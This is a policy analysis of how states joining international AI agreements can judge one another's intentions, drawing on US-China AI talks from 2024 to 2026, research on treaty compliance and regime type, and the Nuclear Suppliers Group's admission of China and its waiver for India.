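An exploitative state may keep its small commitments so that it can cheat on a large one later. If 90% of exploitative states would honour a small commitment, as cooperative states would, members learn little about a state's intentions from seeing it comply.

An exploiter will wait to cheat if the prize for cheating grows fast enough. Suppose cheating wins a one-off prize and ends the agreement, the exploiter gains nothing else while it waits, and it values next year's prize at 80% of the same prize today. It will then wait as long as the prize grows by more than 25% a year. If the prize triples every year, waiting a year is worth 2.4 times as much as cheating now, so the exploiter behaves perfectly until the growth slows. If the prize grows by 10% a year, waiting is worth only 0.88 times as much, so the exploiter cheats at once, while it can still do little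 damage.

Members who want to learn from conduct should therefore start with small stakes and raise them slowly. The economist Joel Watson made a similar case in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) for partners who are unsure of each other's motives. But negotiators can control only some of the stakes in an AI agreement. They can decide how quickly members share models or chips, but the military or commercial value of a secret training run may rise sharply even if the agreement never changes. If that value grew as fast as the world's AI compute, which has more than tripled each year, a patient member that planned to cheat would wait until it could gain more.

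A better approach is to ask for early commitments that an exploiter would be tempted to break. A cap that forces a state to cancel a training run this year reveals more than an annual form does, because an exploiter loses something by complying. This is close to requiring a sacrifice for entry, spread over several stages. It has the same weakness as the sunk costs in Patell and Guest's model, which is that an exploiter will accept every loss if the final prize is large enough.

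### Starting with the committed and admitting the rest later

One compromise between a closed club and an open one is to start with the most committed states and admit others over time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom analysed this approach in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argued that if states join in order of how much cooperation they want, an agreement can gain members with much less loss of depth than many scholars had assumed, because the early members set the terms before the less enthusiastic ones arrive.

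Suppose nine states each prefer a different limit on AI, from 1 (loosest) to 9 (strictest). If all nine write an agreement by majority vote, they will probably settle on 5, the middle preference. If the three keenest states start alone, they will settle on 8. Later arrivals must then decide whether the benefits of membership outweigh a limit stricter than they would like. If changing the limit requires consensus, it stays at 8. If a majority can change it, newcomers will lower it to 5 by the time all nine have joined. Much of the advantage of starting with the keenest states therefore depends on the voting rule, and a consensus rule that protects a strict limit also lets any member block an update.

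European integration is the obvious case in favour of starting with few members. Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, and membership grew more than fourfold while the members built a single market and a common currency. The ozone agreement began with about two dozen signatories, and its limits became stricter as it grew to universal membership. But these are well-known successes, and a fair test would also count small clubs that no other state wanted to join.

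The ozone agreement also supports a rival explanation. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that adding reluctant members weakens an agreement only if everyone must adopt the same policy. The ozone agreement gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits, so admitting them did not require the United States or Europe to do less. If negotiators can set different obligations for different states, they have less reason to keep reluctant states waiting.

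Gray and colleagues raise a different doubt, that early members will choose new members badly. In their computer simulations, members vote for applicants they expect to push decisions in their direction, and the further an applicant's position is from their own, the more likely they are to misjudge it. Each newcomer then votes for others like itself. Groups whose founders hold similar positions grow more slowly and make fewer such mistakes, which favours starting with a committed core. But admitting one or two misjudged states can change such a group permanently. The evidence is theoretical, with North American trade agreements as illustrations, because nobody can rerun an organisation's history without its enlargement.

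The main difficulty for AI is time. The European Community took 16 years after the Treaty of Rome to admit its first new members, while Chinese AI developers are six or seven months behind American ones. A committed core of, say, Britain, Canada and Japan could write good rules on testing models and still be waiting for the United States and China, which build most of them, to join.

Negotiators could instead admit the rivals at the start and phase in the commitments. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a version that Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. They would learn little from the first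 promises until verification was working.

### Do treaties change states or select them?

Members may mistake a state's good conduct for good intentions when the treaty is restraining it. They may also credit the treaty with restraint that the state would have shown anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 states join a treaty and 45 of them comply, while 20 of the 50 outside behave as the treaty requires. The treaty seems to raise compliance from 40% to 90%. But if 42 of the 50 members would have complied without it, the treaty changed the behaviour of only three.

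In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-analysed Beth Simmons's earlier work on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for everyday trade. Simmons had found that governments that accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein modelled acceptance and compliance together, allowing the same unobserved factors to influence both. Political will, for example, could lead a government both to sign and to keep its markets open. Once she accounted for such factors, the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

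Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* that von Stein's results depended on strong assumptions about unobservable factors. They instead used matching, which compares governments that signed with similar governments that didn't, and still found that the commitment improved compliance. However, matching can pair governments that look alike in the data but differ in their political will.

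Later work gives the constraint view more support. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren (2009) found that a state's commitment to Article VIII still influenced policy after power passed to a government with different politics from the one that had accepted it. This is hard to explain if signing only reflects the wishes of the government that signed. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a closer parallel to AI. They tried to correct for the fact that states with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join, and still found that membership reduced the chance that a state would pursue them.

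So treaties probably do both, in proportions that vary. Constraint makes intentions harder for founders to learn. If inspections in the earlier example raised compliance among exploitative states from 60% to 90%, members would be much safer, but they could no longer tell from compliance which states were exploitative. A long record of compliance under strict inspection is therefore weak grounds for relaxing the inspections.

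### The United States and China since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office. Each government probably already knew the complaints it heard from the other.

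In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, describes this agreement as the precedent for the two countries' recent military promise. The agreement was useful as a shared position, but it gave almost no evidence of either country's intentions, because a government that hoped to dominate the world would be just as reluctant as any other to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine.

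The subject came up again in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although it came two years after the Geneva talks. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg also reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests that week. That makes Beijing's interest in AI safety harder to interpret, since a government could offer to cooperate on safety mainly to get chips.

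The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on days later provided a small early test, because each side published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two governments would call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The name itself was unimportant, but Beijing could learn that American officials might announce more than it thought it had agreed to, and Washington could learn that Chinese officials would not confirm what it had announced.

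The same thing happened on a more serious matter in November. On the 10th, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. After Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it. American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, according to Centrum.cz, and neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans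 in charge of military AI*.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would cover. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. In that article Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, interprets American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological lead.

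New American restrictions on chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). This gave Beijing some evidence that Washington was willing to talk about risk but not, so far, to give up any of its lead for an agreement. That evidence was useful, and it came from American conduct outside any shared agreement.

Washington could see that Beijing kept talking despite the restrictions, but Beijing would have done so whether it wanted an agreement or wanted to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the same article, thinks Beijing's goal is to "keep dragging things out". China's record on other promises is mixed. It is on track to meet its 2026 pledge to buy American soybeans but has delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases.

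In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggests that results on something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build mutual trust. That may help the US and Chinese governments work together, but the trust would carry over to AI only in part, because a country that cancels a training run as promised gives up a possible advantage, without getting goods in return as it does when it buys soybeans.

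Since 2024, the two governments have made few commitments on AI that each could see the other keep or break. The incident channel could be one, though Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The governments could, for example, promise to notify each other within three days of discovering that a model developed in one country had broken into computers in the other. The victims would often detect the break-in themselves, so their government could check whether the notice had come. A promise to report accidents inside a company's laboratory would be much harder to check.

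### Experts and China's safety association

States can learn something about rivals' intentions without an agreement between governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on AI and national security in 2019, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. Experts can speak more freely than diplomats because their statements don't commit their governments, but for the same reason their agreement is weak evidence of what those governments would accept.

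China's AI Safety and Development Association falls between official and unofficial channels. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing institutions whose main job in 2025 was to represent China in international discussions. Its experts include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has been prominent in the scientists' dialogues, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Its leaders say they have the government's support, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. A foreign official who hears a warning from the association can't be sure whether it reflects government policy or the views of a few professors.

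The association did not test models itself, but some of its members did. Singer and colleagues report that groups including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had tested, for example, whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. Foreign evaluators could learn more by comparing tests than by exchanging statements.

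Such a comparison would be easiest with the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, since anyone can download them. American and Chinese evaluators could test the same model separately, seal their results and then exchange them. Each side could repeat the other's tests and would notice if the other had left out a dangerous finding. Neither government would have to join an agreement or open a data centre to inspectors. The exercise would show whether the other side's evaluators were competent and candid about published models, but not what either country's secret models could do.

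## Does a state's political system reveal its AI intentions?

An agreement's founders need years to learn a state's intentions from its conduct, but they can see at once whether it holds free elections. If democracies reliably kept their word, even an easy values test like GPAI's would be useful, because it would sort states by a trait that predicts their behaviour.

People who argue that a state's political system reveals its AI intentions often merge three claims: that the political system predicts whether the state will keep an agreement, how it will use AI on its own people, and how hard it will race to build more powerful AI. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

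### Why a democracy's promises might mean more

The best-known theory of how a political system can reveal a state's intentions is about threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a public contest in which either leader can start a war, give way or raise the stakes at any time. Giving way costs a leader support at home, and these "audience costs" are higher the longer the contest has lasted. Leaders who don't care enough about an issue to fight will avoid risking this loss, so each side learns the other's true preferences by watching whether it escalates. Other scholars concluded that democratic leaders could send such signals best, because voters can remove them from office.

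The same reasoning can apply to promises. A president who publicly promises to cap AI training runs may lose the next election if reporters catch them breaking the promise. Exposure is also more likely in a democracy, where courts can order the release of documents and engineers can talk to the press. Courts and reporters could therefore deter cheating, as inspectors do.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but kept running a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Democracies can keep large secrets too, at least in wartime. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it.

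Audience costs may also restrain leaders without revealing much about their intentions. They resemble the penalty in Patell and Guest's model, which can make an aggressive government behave exactly like a restrained one. Audience costs also depend on voters' disapproval, and some voters might applaud a president who broke a limit on AI to stay ahead of China.

### Do democracies keep their word?

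Early tests seemed to support the theory. In records of military disputes, states were less likely to fight back when the challenger was a democracy. The political scientist Jessica Weeks showed in 2008 that this result came from treating all autocracies alike. In many autocracies, party or army elites can remove a leader, and foreign governments know it. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev this way in 1964. Weeks therefore separated autocracies partly by whether the leader personally controlled the security services and senior appointments.

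She estimated that from 1946 to 1999, allowing for factors such as relative power, a target would resist a threat about 27% of the time if the challenger was a democracy, a single-party state or a monarchy run by a ruling family. The figure was 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for dictatorships centred on one person. By this classification, China's threats would have been about as credible as a democracy's. But Xi Jinping has since ended presidential term limits and purged senior generals, so China may now be closer to a dictatorship centred on one person.

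Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that most of the apparent democratic victories in the standard data sets were not successful threats. In the 210 military threats they examined from 1918 to 2001, democracies did no better than other states. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) explain the earlier results by arguing that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war, and so can choose their crises more carefully.

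In a study of 35 years of disputes, Potter and Baum found that voters learn of foreign-policy blunders only where the media reach widely and the opposition is robust. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs for each country, rather than using democracy as a proxy, and finds that a free press matters. Some democracies lack these features, so an agreement's founders could look for them directly.

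These studies concern threats to fight, whereas an AI agreement would depend on promises to hold back. Research on alliances and treaties is more relevant, but its results conflict. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate alliance commitments in wartime, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less reliable in aiding allies. Beth Simmons found that respect for the rule of law predicted compliance with the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII better than democratic participation did.

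The claim about compliance has some support, but more for courts and a free press than for elections. Even courts and a free press may do little to ensure compliance when a military AI project is secret, because judges and reporters would struggle to examine it.

Democracies are not clearly keener to join international organisations either. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines membership of all formal international organisations from 1816 to 2023. Over the whole period, states that were more democratic belonged to more organisations, but the link held mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s. It has generally been absent since 2000, when states created every AI body discussed so far.

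Weeks's figure for new democracies might suggest that established members write strict entry rules to protect themselves from unstable newcomers. *Not letting ‘bad apples’ spoil the bunch* (Kaoutzanis, Poast and Urpelainen, 2016) focuses instead on democratising states that found organisations and choose the rules themselves. These states often found organisations to solve problems at home as well as abroad. A fragile democracy that needs an organisation's support has a lot to lose if an unreliable member discredits the organisation, so it would have reason to make entry difficult. Strict rules could then reflect the founders' own weakness as much as their uncertainty about applicants, but Conjecture M2 considers only the uncertainty.

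### What six governments signed

The record on AI so far consists mostly of non-binding texts. Besides the Bletchley and Paris statements, governments have issued declarations at summits on responsible military AI. Fox News (2024) reports that about 60 states, including the United States, backed a "blueprint" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, while China and about 30 other participants did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed the declaration. The UN General Assembly has also voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control.

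| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul military text, 2024 | UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2025 | A Coruña military text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Endorsed | For | Refused | Against | Did not endorse |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Endorsed | For | Refused | For | Endorsed |
| France | Signed | Endorsed | For | Signed | For | Endorsed |
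| India | Signed | Did not endorse | Abstained | Signed | For or absent | Did not endorse |
| China | Signed | Did not endorse | Abstained | Signed | Abstained | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Did not endorse | Against | Did not sign | Against | Did not endorse |

France, a democracy, has the most cooperative record and Russia, an autocracy, has the least cooperative, but the records of the states between them don't follow political system. India, a democracy, has the same record of signatures as China. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

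The wider votes were similarly mixed. In December 2025 the resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). By most counts the world has fewer than a hundred democracies, so at least sixty of the states in favour were probably not democracies. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Cuba and Venezuela as co-sponsors alongside Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Israel and the United States voted against, and Poland and Argentina abstained.

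Fear of a neighbour explains some states' votes on autonomous weapons better than their political systems do. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists fifteen states that abstained in 2024, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. All six have elected governments and are either at war with Russia or worried that Russia will attack them next, which gives them an obvious reason to keep cheap autonomous weapons available.

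A state's vote against a resolution can also be a poor guide to its policy. In 2025 the United States, Britain and France joined Russia in opposing a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. But the three Western governments had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes are weak evidence that they want machines to make those decisions.

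Signatures are weak evidence too, because signing the Paris statement is as easy for a government as endorsing the OECD principles. A scrupulous government might even be less willing to sign if it would feel bound to carry out the text. China's record shows how little we can infer from either choice. It backed a call to action at the first military-AI summit in 2023, then declined the Seoul text a year later without explaining why. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that Beijing is wary of any agreement it did not help to design, which is plausible but is his guess.

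### Willingness to race

The debate over autonomous weapons is the closest thing to a public test of which states will accept limits on military AI. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states backed a resolution on 29 October 2026 urging negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China was among nine states that abstained. The United States had instead proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding text. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, regards as calculated ambiguity.

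Three weeks later, at talks in Geneva, around 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The conference decided by consensus and ended with a promise of further talks within two years. It left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

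The states that resisted include two democracies and three autocracies. The United States, Russia and Israel can all build autonomous weapons, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept constraints. A state's capability predicts its resistance better than whether it is a democracy, but not perfectly. France is also a major arms producer, yet a week before the October vote it joined 50 countries that called human control over the use of force "urgent".

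There are only two frontier AI states to compare. The United States, a democracy, is ahead, and its president says that whoever wins AI wins. China, an autocracy, is trying to catch up. A state's position in the race probably affects its willingness to slow down more than its political system does, and two cases are too few to show otherwise. Of the three claims, this one has the least evidence.

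### Surveillance at home and abroad

Founders can predict much more from a state's regime type about how its government will treat its own people than about which technology it will buy. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, such as facial recognition and smart policing. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Among advanced democracies, 51% used such systems, compared with 37% of closed autocracies.

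That gap does not mean that democracies are more repressive. Rich countries can afford more technology, and the survey counted lawful and abusive uses alike. A camera network is less dangerous in a country where a judge can suppress its evidence than in Xinjiang, where Chinese police used one to track Uyghurs. The difference comes from courts and rights, which are part of what people mean by democracy, so regime type is close to a direct measure of the danger.

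Trade in the technology follows regime type more closely. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports of AI showed no such pattern. Unrest could lead a government both to buy the technology and to restrict freedoms, so the trade data can't show how much the imports added to repression.

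A group that wants common rules on facial recognition therefore has good reason to consider an applicant's political system. That information is much less useful for an agreement on dangerous training runs, because a government that spies on its citizens can still fear losing control of a superintelligent system, and one that protects privacy can be reckless about that risk.

### When voters change the government

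Elections make a leader answerable for broken promises, but they also let a new leader abandon a predecessor's promises. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, days before the United States signed the Bletchley declaration. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks later. By the end of that year the United States had gone from supporting the UN resolution on autonomous weapons to opposing it.

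Democracies have also reversed international commitments. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Fairley and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and Britain among the other democracies that have left major organisations or considered leaving.

If each change of government had a 30% chance of reversing AI policy, a commitment would have a 49% chance of surviving two changes. An autocracy's policy is not necessarily more stable. China changed its position on military AI between 2023 and 2024 under the same leader. India, a democracy, voted against the UN's autonomous-weapons resolution in 2023, according to the United Nations, and abstained in 2024, with Narendra Modi in office throughout.

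In the Article VIII research described in the previous section, a commitment still influenced later governments with different politics, which gives some reason for optimism about binding treaties. But most AI commitments so far are executive decisions or declarations, which a new president can drop without asking the legislature.

Democracies usually reverse their commitments in public, which helps the other members. A candidate campaigns against an agreement, wins and announces a withdrawal, while a government that cheats in secret gives no warning. The 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would give the remaining members time to respond. But a president who gave notice in the first week of a four-year term could leave the agreement with three years of the term left.

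## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group's membership fights show

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, is one of the closest precedents for a club of states that supply AI chips. For half a century, its members have had to decide which states to trust with dangerous technology. Its entry criteria do not mention democracy. China, a one-party state, joined in 2004, while India, the world's largest democracy, applied in 2016 and is still not a member.

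### Five factors and a consensus

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response, according to Kerr (2010), in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Seven governments met in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. France had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and its diplomats complained that limits on sales to unstable countries were on "dangerous ground". They relented after Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, gave them assurances, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The other founders probably tolerated France's position because buyers could easily have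 turned to France if it had stayed outside the group.

The group publishes guidelines on what its members should sell and on what terms, covering both equipment made specially for nuclear use and dual-use goods. Since 1992 members have agreed to sell the specialised equipment to a state that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts "full-scope safeguards", meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all its nuclear activities. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government issues its own export licences, and the group has no secretariat and no procedure for blocking a member's sale.

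The group's description of itself, in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), lists five factors that members should consider when a government applies:

- It can supply goods that the guidelines cover, or such goods pass through its territory.
- It follows the guidelines.
- It has export-control laws that put them into effect.
- It belongs to the NPT, one of five regional treaties against nuclear weapons or an equivalent agreement, and complies fully with it.
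- It supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Members then decide by consensus, as the Antarctic parties do. The listed criteria leave some flexibility, because they are factors to consider "among others". The Diplomat's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group at the Crossroads* (2013) nevertheless calls the treaty requirement the one inflexible criterion. Brazil met that requirement when it joined the group in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT, because it already belonged to the Latin American treaty.

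The requirement to join the NPT screens applicants unevenly, because joining means giving up much more for some states than for others. Most states that join give up the right to build nuclear weapons, which is a real sacrifice for a government that wants them. China could join and keep its arsenal because it had tested a weapon before the 1967 cut-off, whereas India would have to disarm. India's refusal to join therefore shows that it wants to keep its weapons, which was already known. The refusal is much weaker evidence of whether India would sell enrichment equipment to a third country, which is the behaviour a suppliers' group most needs to predict.

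The group's members have known since the early 1990s that NPT membership is an imperfect guide to a state's intentions. Iraq had joined the treaty and then bought dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme. In 1994 the group agreed that a member should approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer had signed.

### China joins and keeps its customer

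When China joined in 2004, it had built one reactor for Pakistan, at Chashma, and had agreed to build a second. Pakistan has never joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards, so a new sale would have broken the 1992 rule. The other members accepted that China could finish the work it had already promised.

Around 2010, plans emerged for Chinese companies to build two more reactors at Chashma. Beijing said a pre-2004 agreement with Pakistan covered them, while American officials said China had not declared them when it joined the group. The reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017, and China has since built two much larger ones near Karachi.

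Members could infer little about China's intentions from the entry factors. China could supply nuclear goods, belonged to the NPT and had export-control laws, but a government that intends to keep supplying a friend can meet all these conditions, since it also issues the licences. A demand that China give up its contracts with Pakistan would have revealed more, because a China that intended to follow the group's rules would have lost some reactor sales, while one that didn't would have lost an important strategic relationship. By exempting old contracts, the members waived the entry condition most likely to distinguish the two.

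China's reactor sales to Pakistan don't prove that the group's members were wrong to admit it. The IAEA inspects the reactors and no evidence links them to Pakistani bombs, so the known harm is to the rule on full-scope safeguards. Outside the group, China could have sold the same reactors without having to offer an excuse. But the exemption for existing contracts was badly drafted for members who doubted China's intentions. They could have asked for a closed list of those contracts, with the number of reactors and an expiry date for the exemption.

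A club of chip suppliers would face the same difficulty. If an applicant had promised a foreign customer 50,000 chips "and subsequent orders", the existing members would want to know how many orders that could cover before admitting it.

### How India got a waiver

*Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni 2008) explains that the 1992 rule also cut off nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India, reversing a policy that the United States had persuaded other countries to adopt. American companies could not trade on the terms he wanted unless the group changed its rules or made an exception.

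Members met in Vienna in August 2008 and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition and wanted firmer conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon and a ban on selling it the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. China also expressed reservations late in the talks.

A second meeting began on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reaffirmed his country's commitments on disarmament and non-proliferation in a statement that the doubters could cite. On 6 September the 45 governments adopted the waiver by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists all six objectors and China among the participants.

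The consensus owed a lot to American power. *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008) describes "enormous pressure" from Bush and his administration. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which opposed the waiver, condemned the "strong-arm pressure" on the six. A consensus rule formally gives New Zealand the same veto as the United States, but using it would have meant publicly obstructing a superpower's main diplomatic project, perhaps alone. The six states' consent therefore doesn't show that they were persuaded by the waiver.

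The official text, IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, bases the waiver on seven commitments and actions by India. Their cost to India varied a lot.

| India's commitment or action | What it required of India |
|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military nuclear sites, in phases, and declare the civilian ones | A new division of its programme, with military sites still closed to inspectors |
| Agree on IAEA safeguards for the civilian sites | Inspections at more reactors |
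| Sign an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' powers | More access, again only at civilian sites |
| Refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it | Continuing its existing policy |
| Run an effective national export-control system | Enforcing laws it had mostly passed |
| Match its control lists to the group's and follow the guidelines | Following rules it had no vote on |
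| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending production of bomb material | Continuing a policy in force since 1998 |

Several of India's commitments would have been no harder to make if its intentions had been bad. The separation plan came closest to a useful entry requirement, but India chose which sites to call civilian. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, on the civilian list and kept the other eight closed to inspectors.

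In return, members could sell India nuclear equipment, technology and dual-use goods for peaceful use at inspected civilian sites, despite the rule requiring full-scope safeguards. The other guidelines still applied, including the special restraint on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members had to tell one another at each annual meeting which transfers they had approved. The group's chair would consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India could not block them.

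The objectors got less than they wanted on nuclear testing. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the waiver does not directly mention future Indian tests. Any member can call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one, and members then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which covers nuclear explosions by a buyer and lets suppliers agree to end transfers. The waiver, which has no expiry date, is also "without prejudice to national positions", so a government could stop its own sales without waiting for the others.

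### Benefits without a vote

The waiver gave India much of the trade benefit of membership, but no seat in the group. Other outsiders get far less. Any state may declare to the IAEA in writing that it will follow the guidelines, but the group describes such declarations as bringing "no rights or privileges". The group does not check whether the state follows the guidelines, and the declaration counts only as one factor if the state later applies to join.

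This arrangement let members extend the rules to an important outsider without giving it a veto. Members could update the guidelines while consulting India, and India promised to follow them. An outsider may resent rules that a club writes for it, and members concede that other countries have accused the group of imposing requirements on states that had no part in making them. India had reasons to accept this in 2008, mainly that its reactors needed foreign uranium and that the waiver ended decades of isolation.

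A permanent waiver also reduces members' bargaining power. Suppose full membership was worth 10 to India, with 8 coming from trade and 2 from a vote and prestige. Before the waiver, members could in principle have asked for sacrifices worth almost 10. Afterwards, joining would bring India only another 2, far too little to persuade it to disarm and sign the NPT. India has sometimes said it wants a seat to secure raw materials for its power stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The waiver already allows those sales, so a seat would mostly add influence over the rules and the assurance that others can't rewrite them at India's expense.

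### Two applications and China's objection

President Barack Obama backed India's full membership in 2010, and a year later American officials circulated a paper inside the group arguing for it, according to Biswas, an Indian analyst. Their best textual argument was that members only have to consider the entry factors, so an applicant might fail one and still get in. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days.

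At their annual meeting in Seoul in June 2016, the members discussed India, declared "firm support" for full implementation of the NPT, and promised further discussion of states outside it, as DeshGujarat's *NSG indicates no exception will be made in the case of India* (2016) reports. China's stated objection is that India has not signed the NPT. ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* gives the American view that India meets all the qualifications and that China's veto keeps it out. China has also asked for common criteria for all applicants outside the treaty, which in practice ties India's application to that of Pakistan, China's close partner.

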